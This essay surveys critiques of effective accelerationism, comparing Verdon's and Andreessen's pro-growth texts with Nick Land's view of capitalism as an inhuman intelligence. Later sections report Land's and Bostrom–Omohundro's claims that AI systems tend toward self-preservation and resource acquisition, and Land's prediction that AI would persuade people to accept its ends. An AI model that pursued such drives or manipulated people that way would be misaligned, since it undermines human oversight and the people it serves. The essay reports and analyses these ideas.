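# Critiques of effective accelerationism as hidden humanism and corporate disruption rhetoric

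## What effective accelerationism is and what its critics say it hides

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters call for the fastest possible technological progress, driven by free markets and centred on artificial intelligence. They hold that unrestricted innovation will do more against poverty, war and climate change than caution or regulation could. Many also want civilisation to spread beyond Earth and use ever more energy. They call people who want AI to develop more slowly "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists).

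The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is partly a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described the name as a play on that movement, many of whose members worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The name also comes from accelerationism, an older and stranger body of thought about capitalism. Much of the quarrel over e/acc is about how much of that older thought it kept.

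### Origin and spread

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google, ran a Twitter account under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Early in the Covid pandemic, he and a handful of other pseudonymous users started having late-night audio discussions there about where the world was going. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, many of them worked for large technology companies, found their employers timid, and hid their names to avoid trouble at work. Verdon later recalled wanting to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

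In May 2022 four accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter that is the movement's earliest known text. Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter the same month, in a post he has since admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The philosopher Vincent Lê, in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026), credits only Beff Jezos and Bayeslord with founding the movement, but Verdon, writing as beff in the July 2022 bullet points *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, refers readers to "the original post by Swarthy". Supporters like to call the movement leaderless, as Studio Dirt noted, and they are right in one respect, since no single text binds everyone who uses the label.

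The July 2022 notes are still the closest thing effective accelerationism has to a founding doctrine. In them, Verdon argues that matter tends to organise itself to capture and use energy, that life, intelligence and markets are examples of this tendency, and that people should help it along.

Few people outside a corner of Twitter would have come across these ideas if investors had not picked them up. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their profiles by September 2023. Andreessen co-founded an early web browser and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tan runs Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups. Asparouhova's list of sympathisers also includes one co-founder each of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former state official. Adding a tag to a profile is a small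 commitment and easy to reverse. By January 2024, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) was writing that Andreessen had "at one time" put it in his bio.

Andreessen's larger contribution was the roughly 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which Fortune (2023) called an effective-accelerationist manifesto. Its list of "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Most people who have heard of e/acc probably have this text in mind, although nobody behind the four original accounts wrote it, and it differs from Verdon's notes on an important point discussed below.

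In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against Verdon's wishes, that he was Beff Jezos. The magazine had a forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of the two voices, and said the disclosure was in the public interest. By then Verdon had co-founded Extropic, a startup designing a new kind of chip for AI, which announced $14.1 million in funding that month. On the Lex Fridman podcast at the end of December, he spoke of building a "viral optimistic movement". Lê writes that technology figures aligned with e/acc strongly backed Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race, and that after the result Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name.

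### Older meanings of accelerationism

Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in a 1967 novel, but its current use began as a criticism in the theorist Benjamin Noys's *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Noys was criticising a group of French books from the 1970s. In one of them, *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further, and leaned towards pushing. Noys described adherents of this idea as wanting "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". In *Radical Philosophy*, David Cunningham places the term within Noys's wider criticism of "affirmationism" in recent continental philosophy. Other writers then adopted the term for their own views.

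Nick Land is the philosopher most people now associate with accelerationism, though he did not use the word for his work in the 1990s. He taught at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small and unruly theory collective, in 1995. He came to see capitalism and technology as a single runaway process heading towards artificial superintelligence. In his view, humans neither steer this process nor stand to gain from it. By 2017 he had accepted the name, and in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* he warned readers that they would probably be too slow to think the matter through. In a sentence Blaze Media quotes from the same essay, he refused to distinguish destroying capitalism from intensifying it. His politics had moved far to the right by then, and Spike Art Magazine describes him as denouncing democratic government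 and humanism in favour of rule by technology itself. Andreessen also counts Land among his patron saints, and the journalist Matthew d'Ancona adds that Land would firmly deny being an optimist. Land has nonetheless expressed support for e/acc.

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out a left-wing accelerationism in their 2013 *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. They complained that political imagination had stalled and that "the future has been cancelled", and they urged the left to recover an accelerationist tendency it had suppressed. They wanted to keep the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, above all automation, and use them to move beyond capitalism. An e/acc supporter could share their enthusiasm for the technology but almost none of their other views.

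Violent white supremacists use "accelerationism" in another sense, to mean acts of terror intended to sharpen racial conflict until society breaks apart and a white ethnostate can replace it. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to it. The head of ASIO, Australia's security agency, was referring to these people when he listed "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats in August 2024. E/acc has no connection with them beyond the name, and none of the criticism discussed here depends on one.

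### Humanism, its rivals, and "techno-humanism"

Humanism here means the view that human beings and their flourishing are the measure of value, and that humans can direct history. The newsletter The Paris End emphasizes humanists' belief that people have a unique capacity for reason, which they expect to drive social progress. Andreessen's manifesto has a clear example of humanism, in which he judges markets and technology by what they do for people. He writes that the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to Land and uses for markets and technology as one self-reinforcing system, "may be the most pro-human thing there is" because it works for us.

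Antihumanists deny that people make history and that anything in the universe makes them the measure of value. The most relevant example here is Land, who sees capital as the real agent. On Lê's reading, Land's politics changed from hoping for an insurrection against capitalism as a young man to reactionary views later, but he always wanted to puncture human narcissism, the habit of assuming that reality revolves around us.

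In this dispute, "posthumanism" means the view that intelligence and value may pass to non-human successors, including machines. Verdon writes in his notes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...", and that "parts of e/acc", himself included, are post-humanist because consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Posthumanism differs from Land's position, though the two are easily confused. A posthumanist still cares about something, usually intelligence or consciousness, and hopes that it will last, while Land offers no such hope.

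"Techno-humanism" has two established uses. One comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who uses the term in *Homo Deus* (published in English in 2016) for a creed he expects to grow out of ordinary humanism. Techno-humanists, in his account, accept that *Homo sapiens* as we know it has run its course, and want to use technologies such as genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces to create upgraded humans, while keeping human experience and will at the centre of value. Harari thinks the creed undermines itself because it treats the human will as sacred while developing the tools to redesign it. He contrasts it with "dataism", whose followers are content to hand over to entirely new kinds of entity. Verdon's notes are much closer to dataism. He calls an exclusive focus on transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans through technology, "awfully anthropocentric", and compares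 it to believing that the sun goes round the earth.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to study and promote progress, uses the term in a milder sense. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began publishing in instalments in 2024, he defends science, technology and industry as good because they serve human life and well-being, without requiring that anyone be upgraded. His sense is closer to the complaint about e/acc, with the large difference that he declares his humanism in the title. Neither author uses the term as a name for e/acc, and the critics discussed here make their case in other terms, so as a label for the movement it is shorthand for several arguments.

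### The critique as three claims

Taken apart, those arguments come to this:

1. Supporters of e/acc rely on human-centred values that they do not admit to, while claiming to follow an impersonal process.
2. They assume, without showing it, that growth is good and that markets or technology firms know best how to bring it about.
3. They repeat Silicon Valley's talk of disruption, which presents a firm's overturning of existing industries and rules as progress for everyone, and this talk suits business.

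The charge of hidden humanism comes from people who take Land seriously. Lê objects that e/acc turns a philosophy about the limits of humanity into a promise that technology, even at its most inhuman, "only improves our lives". If the aim were to serve a process indifferent to us, curing disease and ending poverty would be irrelevant. How well the word "hidden" fits depends on the text. Verdon disclaims any special loyalty to humans, so a human-centred assumption in his argument would be concealed. Andreessen says outright in his manifesto that the machines work for us, so it is hard to call his humanism hidden.

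Critics can object to effective accelerationism's view of growth and markets without taking a position on Land. Ali Breland, in Mother Jones, quotes a post in which Beff Jezos called giving to charity "a waste", because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and recommended investing in startups instead. Breland pairs this with Andreessen's statement that "technological innovation in a market system is inherently philanthropic". If innovation for profit is inherently philanthropic, nobody has to check whether a given product helped anyone. Breland replies that a better world is already possible with the tools we have, and that reducing maternal mortality and homelessness does not require a new form of consciousness.

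On disruption, the technology writer Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc and effective altruism both put "a thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. Kevin Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, summarises Silicon Valley's ideology as "move fast and break things, scale at all costs, pump and dump", and thinks the idealism that used to soften it has largely gone. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, made the same association in December 2023 when she warned that "you can't break things when you are talking about AI". Before e/acc existed, Prospect had connected the Warwick group's accelerationism with the industry's belief that technology must be disruptive. Verdon gave the critics support when he listed the movement's aims on the Fridman podcast as "entropy, novelty, disruption, malleability, speed". In defence, Asparouhova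 grants that "disruption" and "acceleration" look the same in the abstract, but says the people who now talk of acceleration have concrete goals in the physical world, whereas the disruptors hoped that software would somehow improve everything. She also concedes that e/acc itself has no such agenda yet, so her defence rests mostly on other people's projects.

A reader can accept any one of the three claims and reject the other two. Crawford is an avowed humanist who thinks growth has been good for people and is ready to argue the point, so from his perspective e/acc would only need to admit its humanism, if it has any. Business Insider's remark that many e/acc proponents are investors, founders and engineers who would gain from faster progress does not settle whether faster progress is good, just as vaccine makers' profits do not make them wrong that vaccines work.

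The critics also disagree with one another. Those who follow Land fault e/acc for caring too much about human beings, or at least for being unable to stop, while the technology critics fault it for caring too little. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (May 2025) attributes to the movement an impulse towards "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative", which Land would hardly consider a fault. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) takes a position in between. It treats Land's attack on humanism as the sharpest available and argues for confronting it directly, but in order to find a morality that keeps human agency. Taken together, the charges describe a movement that is both secretly devoted to human welfare and contemptuous of it. Part of that contradiction comes from the movement's own texts, since a reader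 can fairly complain that Verdon's notes lose sight of people and that Andreessen's manifesto is still concerned with them.

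## The movement's case in its own words

Verdon wrote his July 2022 notes in a hurry, with help from Bayeslord. He was about to found Extropic and had two weeks of holiday left to try philosophy, as he recalled in July 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, in the episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. They posted the notes under the name beff as a list of bullet points, with much jargon and few examples. The points still form an argument that runs from physics through biology and economics to a conclusion about what people should do.

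### The 2022 notes, step by step

The argument has six steps. A descriptive step is a claim about how the world works, and a prescriptive one is a claim about what people ought to do.

1. Life is matter that captures free energy, meaning energy available to do work. Verdon takes this from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source can come to be organised in ways that absorb and dissipate that energy well. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Living things copy themselves, on this account, because more copies use up energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same rule. (Descriptive.)
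2. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. A species adapts over generations, whereas an animal that recognises patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. Verdon supposes that consciousness appears once thinking passes a certain scale and complexity. (Descriptive.)
3. Firms and states are "meta-organisms", wholes made up of many agents, and they compete for resources. Under capitalism the resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation, which Verdon treats as an organism one level higher still. (Descriptive.)
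4. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence. It keeps rearranging civilisation so that any energy or usefulness in the surroundings goes into maintaining and enlarging it. Verdon credits Land with this idea in a footnote. (Descriptive.)
5. Attempts to control such a system from the top will fail in the long run. (Descriptive, though Verdon plainly disapproves of the attempts as well.)
6. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. (Prescriptive.)

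Verdon has the most to say about why central control fails, and this argument barely relies on thermodynamics. He argues that planners' crude models can predict the direct effect of a new regulation and perhaps the effect after that, but not much further, because a society is a chaotic system in which small causes can have large and distant consequences. Planners also see only part of what is going on, because information decays on its way up a hierarchy. Even with total surveillance, they would have to reason with models simple enough for a person to understand and put into words. He adds that central control lets anyone who corrupts the people at the top corrupt everything below them.

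Verdon also argues that people who want to control a society tend to make it more uniform, because uniform things are easier to control. He cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's fitness improves faster when fitness varies more within it, and concludes that a uniform society adapts slowly. Such a society may do well for a while, he argues, but one that lets people experiment will eventually overtake it. He would therefore let the market determine what a new technology is good for. He would also like governments to compete, and is excited by Balaji Srinivasan's idea of "network states", communities with different rules that would vie for members and capital until several workable models emerged.

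Verdon's phrase "will of the universe", which he puts in quotation marks himself, suggests a duty to obey physics. But he also makes a more modest argument that doesn't require obedience. He argues that life and intelligence are a very special state of matter, that most free energy lies outside the solar system, and that a civilisation that tries to stay exactly as it is will eventually meet a change it cannot handle. Anyone who wants life and intelligence to last therefore has a reason to want them to grow, to spread, and to stop depending on one kind of body. On this reading, the duty rests on a wish that most people probably share, and physics is relevant only to how to fulfil it. I think defenders should prefer this version.

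In the remaining bullet points, Verdon answers people who fear advanced AI. He does not expect unconscious "zombie" intelligences to displace conscious ones, because he thinks the conscious ones would compete better. He also observes that humans exist because earlier species repeatedly branched into new ones. If each of those species had feared its offshoots and been able to stop them, there would be no civilisation to protect. He goes well beyond deregulation and wants people to work directly on technology that would carry intelligence into non-biological forms. He describes e/acc as having "faith" in a process whose limit he calls the technocapital singularity.

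### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) holds that "everything good is downstream of growth", which can come from a larger population, natural resources or technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because developed societies are losing population and resources have physical and political limits. In his account, technology raises productivity, so people make more with less. Prices then fall, which amounts to a pay rise for everyone who buys anything, and the money people save creates demand for new goods and new kinds of work. Andreessen believes this process has continued for hundreds of years. As evidence, he says that the world in 2019 had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before.

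Andreessen's case for markets comes mostly from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and the sellers closest to them, and no central office can collect it. Prices make that knowledge usable. When something is expensive, entrepreneurs see an opportunity, produce more of it and bring the price down. For this reason, Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine" and, as Verdon does, a form of intelligence.

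Andreessen also argues that markets can work without good people. He borrows the economist David Friedman's point that people do things for others out of love, for money or because someone forces them. Andreessen prefers money, arguing that love does not extend to millions of strangers and that force has a terrible record. He also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create. He sees no conflict between profit and a welfare system for the vulnerable, since markets produce the wealth that pays for it. He rejects a universal basic income, however, because he thinks people need to be useful.

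Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine "pro-human" because he thinks the gains from technology reach people as lower prices, better-paid work and cures for disease, so a faster machine is better for them. He does not expect AI to break this pattern, citing comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best in the world at everything does better to buy most things from others, because time spent on one task is time taken from a more valuable one. From this he infers that a properly free market will keep employment high however advanced technology becomes. He also imagines a world with enough goods to support 50 billion people or more, which he welcomes because more people would have more ideas.

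He most wants to expand energy and intelligence, each of which helps produce more of the other. He would raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries, then multiply it a thousandfold. He says nuclear fission could already supply virtually unlimited clean power, and he regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 plants that Richard Nixon called for in 1973.

He is blunter about AI, which he says could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He argues that slowing it down will therefore cost lives, and he calls these deaths "a form of murder". The wording is extreme, but e/acc supporters constantly make the serious point behind it, that delay also has victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name them.

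Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that these ideas have demoralised society for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He singles out the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He blames it for holding back nuclear power and believes it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He also counts central planning, bureaucracy and unaccountable experts among the enemies, and, perhaps less predictably for an investor, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (the process by which companies bend regulation to their own advantage). He trusts markets to prevent monopolies. By his own account, then, he is defending competition and does not favour large firms.

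### Where the two texts differ

The most obvious difference is tone. Verdon writes like a physicist drafting lecture notes, using terms such as "hyperparameters" and "partial observability", and apologises at the outset for having put the points together quickly. Andreessen has written a creed, with sentence after sentence beginning "We believe". He calls humans the "apex predator" and reworks a line about beauty and struggle from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. His text is more excitable than Verdon's, but the future he expects is more modest. Andreessen insists that he is no utopian and expects gradual improvements that add up, while Verdon looks forward to a singularity.

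They also argue from different foundations, Andreessen from economics and the history of living standards, and Verdon from thermodynamics and evolution. Different evidence would therefore count against each. If England's hypothesis were wrong, Verdon would lose the first step of his argument, but Andreessen's would be unaffected. Andreessen's argument would be seriously weakened if wages stopped rising with productivity, while no step in Verdon's depends on wages. The two arguments overlap in the middle, where both treat the market as an adaptive intelligence that no planner can match. Both men also value variance.

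Verdon and Andreessen also differ on who should benefit. Verdon wants civilisation and intelligence to benefit, whatever physical form they take. Andreessen means people who buy, work and have children, and he expects machines to keep serving them. Neither man seems to have treated this as a quarrel, and Andreessen listed Beff Jezos, Verdon's pseudonym, first among his patron saints.

### Optimism as a corrective

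Supporters often describe e/acc more as a change of mood than as a theory. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presented it as a cultural counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements". Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) compares it with extropy, a wildly optimistic philosophy of human empowerment through technology that flourished on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. It also cites with approval Verdon's remark that anyone can "fork" e/acc, as programmers copy and modify software, which means a supporter can drop the thermodynamics and keep the rest. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had already proposed one such fork, d/acc.

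The movement's proponents also deny that it belongs to a political party. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says some who share it are on the left and some on the right. He thinks abundance leaves people freer to choose their religion, politics and way of life. An informal Twitter poll that Nadia Asparouhova cites in The New Atlantis found e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Verdon told his followers that the old left-right culture war had given way to one over growth, but he has since moved closer to the right. In the 2026 interview, he told Hsu that he was "aligned with the current admin", meaning Donald Trump's, and praised its leaning towards deregulation.

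Asparouhova's essay is the most considered defence of the movement by someone outside it, and she cares much more about the psychology of engineers than about entropy. She begins with the puzzle of why AI doesn't fit the pattern that the scholar Carlota Perez found in how industrial societies absorb major inventions, from steam and railways to digital communication. In that pattern, technologists champion an invention first, investors rush in, a bubble bursts, and only then does society take stock. With AI, the people building the technology were among the first to sound the alarm. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, many of them AI technologists, initially signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

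To e/acc supporters this looked like a loss of nerve. Asparouhova traces it to the years after the 2016 US election, when much of the public turned against the technology industry and many of its workers became ashamed of their work. She thinks the public had some reason to turn against it, because the industry had fallen into what the investor Peter Thiel called "indefinite optimism", the belief that the future will be better without any idea of how. Her example is a programmer who in 2013 offered a homeless man in New York a choice between $100 and coding lessons. The man chose the lessons and they built a ride-sharing app together, but two years later he was still homeless and no longer coding.

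Asparouhova values e/acc for giving people like Verdon a reason to attempt something hard. He had left his job at a large technology company after three years, disgusted with its status-seeking, then sold his car, moved in with his parents and borrowed money to buy $100,000 worth of processors for his own company. She calls the movement a "cultural mirror" for many such people, while Verdon calls it a "meta philosophy".

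She also disputes the charge of recklessness. According to her, the founders want more people to engage with new technology and plan for its stewardship, and both Verdon and Bayeslord have repeatedly said they support alignment, the effort to make AI systems act consistently with human welfare. Bayeslord described it as "reliability engineering" and called it valuable work. They object to choosing a direction out of fear.

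### The case in 2025 and 2026

By the time Verdon spoke with Hsu for the documentary *Machine God*, he relied less on England's hypothesis and had turned to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living systems last by predicting their surroundings and minimising unpleasant surprises. Verdon's central idea is now persistence. He argues that a system must capture energy to last, and must become more intelligent as its environment grows more complex. He measures a civilisation's progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He is preparing papers with people from Friston's circle to formalise the theory.

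He presents this as a rival to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, which he says is very popular among effective altruists. He argues that pain signals a threat to our survival or our chance of passing on our genes, and pleasure signals the opposite, but that both signals are noisy. Someone who maximises pleasure may therefore end up with slot machines, endless short videos or drugs. Verdon would rather aim for persistence, which he thinks is what the signals are for, and he believes physics offers an objective way to measure it.

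He draws the slogan "Accelerate or die" from this. Organisms, companies and cultures that stop adapting fade out, so humanity would not last long if it refused to change. He expects some people to use AI to alter their biology and some to merge with machines, while purely artificial minds develop separately. He hopes humans and machines will live in symbiosis, with neither a parasite on the other.

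In the newest part of his case, Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger from AI is a large gap in capability between whoever has the best systems and everyone else, because the stronger party could predict and dominate the weaker. He argues that central control would widen this gap. To stop AI development everywhere, a government would have to police every computer on the planet, and he thinks an office with that much power would attract the people who should not hold it, even if its founders meant well. He therefore wants AI spread as widely as possible, through open-source models and personal systems that their users own, and he proposes a kind of Second Amendment for computing power. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because he thinks they are good only for destruction, whereas defenders can use AI to protect the same systems that attackers use it to threaten.

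Hsu raised the objection he would expect from a worried opponent, that society should keep as much variety as possible but cut off the small chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that this is impossible. He argued that disruptive inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes as disasters, so a society that suppresses the extremes loses the inventions along with the disasters, and that a rigid system eventually fails when the world around it changes. He also warned of "hyperstition", a belief that helps to bring about what it describes. He argued that people who dwell on AI catastrophe start exploring how to build what they fear.

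He has softened on regulation, saying he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is right. He argued that because little information reaches the top of a society, only a few simple controls should come from there, and he gave the Federal Reserve as an example of a body that makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some AI regulation of this kind, but he thought none of the current proposals had the right scope and preferred no regulation for now. He also acknowledged that, because social media rewarded extremes, his online persona took the position directly opposite the prevailing one to pull opinion towards the middle.

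Andreessen has changed his case less. In August 2025 his firm, a16z, posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), an episode of the philosophy podcast Hermitix, but the conversation appears to date from 2023. The episode notes list thermodynamics and human progress among the topics, so he evidently knows Verdon's foundations even though he left them out of the manifesto. On New Year's Day 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026), a discussion from October 2023 in which the two business partners answered listeners' questions about the manifesto.

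The newer material is about jobs. In *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, Andreessen (2026) argued that technological change has been very slow for fifty years while population growth has declined, and that without AI "we'd be in a panic" about the economy. He sees AI and robots as arriving just when the world needs them, and expects the remaining human workers to be "at a premium, not at a discount" because there will be fewer of them. That June, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributed many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity, and predicted that AI would expand what people can do rather than replace them.

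## The charge from accelerationist philosophers: e/acc keeps humans at the centre

Andreessen took the term "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, but he expects the machine to go on serving people, while Land expects it to outgrow them. According to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Andreessen has nonetheless called Land his "favorite philosopher". Several writers who know Land's work well think e/acc has kept his vocabulary and discarded his main claim. Their complaint rests on Land's idea of capitalism, which is stranger than an economist's.

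### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Land gave the best-known version of his theory in "Meltdown", a talk at the University of Warwick in the spring of 1994. In the talk, a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth. The process begins in the Renaissance, when rational calculation, ocean navigation and trade start to reinforce one another, and it speeds up until social order crumbles and markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". The New Yorker reports that few people understood the talk at the time. Its line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future" has since become famous.

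Land holds that "capitalism is AI", a phrase Matthew d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. This is a stronger claim than the common view that capitalism produces AI because firms build it for profit. A market economy tries many products and methods at once, drops those that lose money and puts more resources into those that make it. This process finds solutions that no participant could have planned, and it works without anyone understanding the whole. Land treats it as an intelligence in its own right and computers as a late stage of it. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê describes capitalism and AI in Land's theory as "structurally isomorphic", meaning that they have the same form although they consist of different things.

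Verdon accepts this much, and credits Land with it. But Land doesn't think the intelligence is on our side. In 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from "enemy resources", by which he meant mankind. He seems to mean this as more than a metaphor. In Monica Sobchak's October 2025 interview for The Spectator, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, he said that providence and retrocausality (causes that lie later in time than their effects) were the interesting questions, and that much of what he had written felt as though it came from the future. A cautious reader can take the invasion as a metaphor, meaning that perhaps we understand early capitalism by knowing what it grows into, as we understand an acorn by knowing about oaks.

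Quoting Land's 1990s texts as his settled opinion carries some risk. Clarice Pelotas Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, notes that he tends to distance himself from what he wrote between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, and has described those texts as belonging to "another life". He kept the central claim, however. In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, he wrote that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its temporary host, not its master.

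### How means become ends

People usually think of machines and money as means. We build an oven to bake bread, and we bake bread to eat it. Lê argues that competition reverses this order. Suppose two bakeries make the same profit, and one owner spends it on holidays while the other buys a better oven. The second bakery can soon sell its bread for less, and the first must then invest as well or close. Even owners who care only about holidays end up spending much of their profit on ovens. Across a whole economy, producers put most of their profits into better means of production, which bring in more profit to reinvest in the same way. Improving the equipment becomes, in effect, the purpose of the system. Competition also shows producers which improvements are real, since a better technique lowers costs and raises profits.

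Lê calls this a "means-ends reversal", and Land told him that he agreed with "a huge amount" of the account. Lê also extends it beyond economics. He argues that an agent needs some power to get whatever it wants, and follows Nietzsche in concluding that power was the fundamental goal all along. He finds a weaker form of the same idea in AI safety research, in the "instrumental convergence thesis" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They hold that an AI with almost any goal will pursue certain subgoals, because those help with nearly everything. Land, who also draws on Omohundro, lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among these drives, and adds maximising cognitive ability.

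The extension is weaker than the argument about bakeries. An agent that seeks power to achieve a goal still has that goal, and Lê concedes that Bostrom and Omohundro do not "fully make the reversal". Competition gives him a better mechanism, because it removes firms that reinvest too little, whatever their owners want. Yet even the bakery with the best oven survives only if it sells bread that somebody wants to eat. Firms can therefore be forced to keep reinvesting and still serve their customers well, which is roughly what Andreessen believes. Land's conclusion follows only if the customers, like the workers, need not be human.

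Land regards people as parts that capital has needed so far to do its work and carry its desires, but will eventually do without. At an event in San Francisco in early 2026, the political writer Curtis Yarvin wondered whether people might make money by selling their organs once machines had taken all the jobs. Land replied that "our new robot overlords do not need human organs". He doesn't expect people to keep the work that calls for tenderness either. He says language models have turned out to be stunningly good at "all the squishy stuff", and he predicts a large market for robots that look after the elderly. Andreessen, by contrast, thinks human workers will be at a premium in the future.

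Land therefore rejects two humanist claims, that people are the measure of value and that they can direct history. In the 2017 essay he compares the situation of modern societies to a "brake failure". He argues that thinking takes time, that the time available keeps shrinking, and that institutions are losing the ability to decide anything before it happens, so that events "increasingly just happen". On this view, politics is mostly a series of failed attempts to brake. Lê suggested to Land that we could even see politics as an AI safety project, in which social democrats and fascists try to subordinate the capitalist intelligence and communists try to abolish it. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous". In those terms, Andreessen's assurance that the machine works for us is in effect a claim that capital is already a friendly AI and nobody needs to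 tame it.

### The charge, step by step

The objection to e/acc is short once Land's theory is in place. It runs as follows:

1. Accelerationism holds that markets and technology form a process with ends of its own, and that human welfare is not one of them.
2. E/acc holds that this process works for human beings.
3. Both cannot be true.
4. So e/acc has borrowed accelerationism's name and reversed its thesis.

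Lê comes closest to this form of the argument in his Aeon essay of June 2026. He discusses e/acc alongside the white supremacists who also use the term accelerationism, and says "both have it wrong". He thinks neither reflects the original theory, which he calls "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". His main evidence that e/acc departs from that theory is the "pro-human" passage in Andreessen's manifesto.

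Lê cares about the difference because he thinks Land has had one aim throughout, which is to stop us from modelling reality on ourselves. Death is the plainest obstacle to such modelling, because none of our beliefs or values will outlast it. Around 1988 Land hoped that an insurrection against capitalism would break the habit. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would break it more effectively, since an artificial superintelligence would show how limited and accidental human intelligence is. Land therefore welcomed technology as a blow to human self-importance. Someone who welcomes the same technology because it will cure diseases and raise wages puts humans back at the centre, from which Land wanted to remove them.

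Lê's book *Unknown Lands* came out in 2025, but Cameron Hurst (2026) reports in *Land Down Under* that Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, years before e/acc existed. He therefore did not develop this reading of Land to attack e/acc, and is less likely to have exaggerated Land's antihumanism for the sake of the contrast.

Matt Southey, in "A Brief History of Accelerationism" in The Latecomer, illustrates the objection with turkeys pleased with their rations before Thanksgiving. Months of daily feeding fit the theory that the farm is run for the turkeys' benefit, but also the theory that the farmer is fattening them for slaughter, and the two theories make the same predictions until Thanksgiving. Andreessen's evidence of rising wages and living standards is similarly ambiguous. We would expect such gains if the machine works for us, but also if it has merely depended on us, since an economy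 that depends on healthy, educated workers who can afford its products will tend to produce them. We cannot infer from these gains what will happen when the economy no longer depends on such workers.

The turkey image shows only that past benefits are weak evidence about a future in which conditions change, not how likely the slaughter is. A farmer has a plan for the turkeys, but it is disputed whether capital has a plan for anybody. Unlike turkeys, people can also study how the farm works, own shares in it and, in many countries, vote on how to run it.

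Land would not be much reassured that people like what they are getting. At the same San Francisco gathering, the musician Grimes asked him whether the machines could be directed towards human ends, and said she felt an urge to make it all stop and "see beauty more". He answered that human desire is only a vessel and predicted, in The New Yorker's account, that AI would persuade her to find "technology eating the universe" more beautiful. His answer is disturbing, and also convenient for his theory. If our contentment is no evidence that the process serves us, because the process may have produced it, it is hard to say what could count against him.

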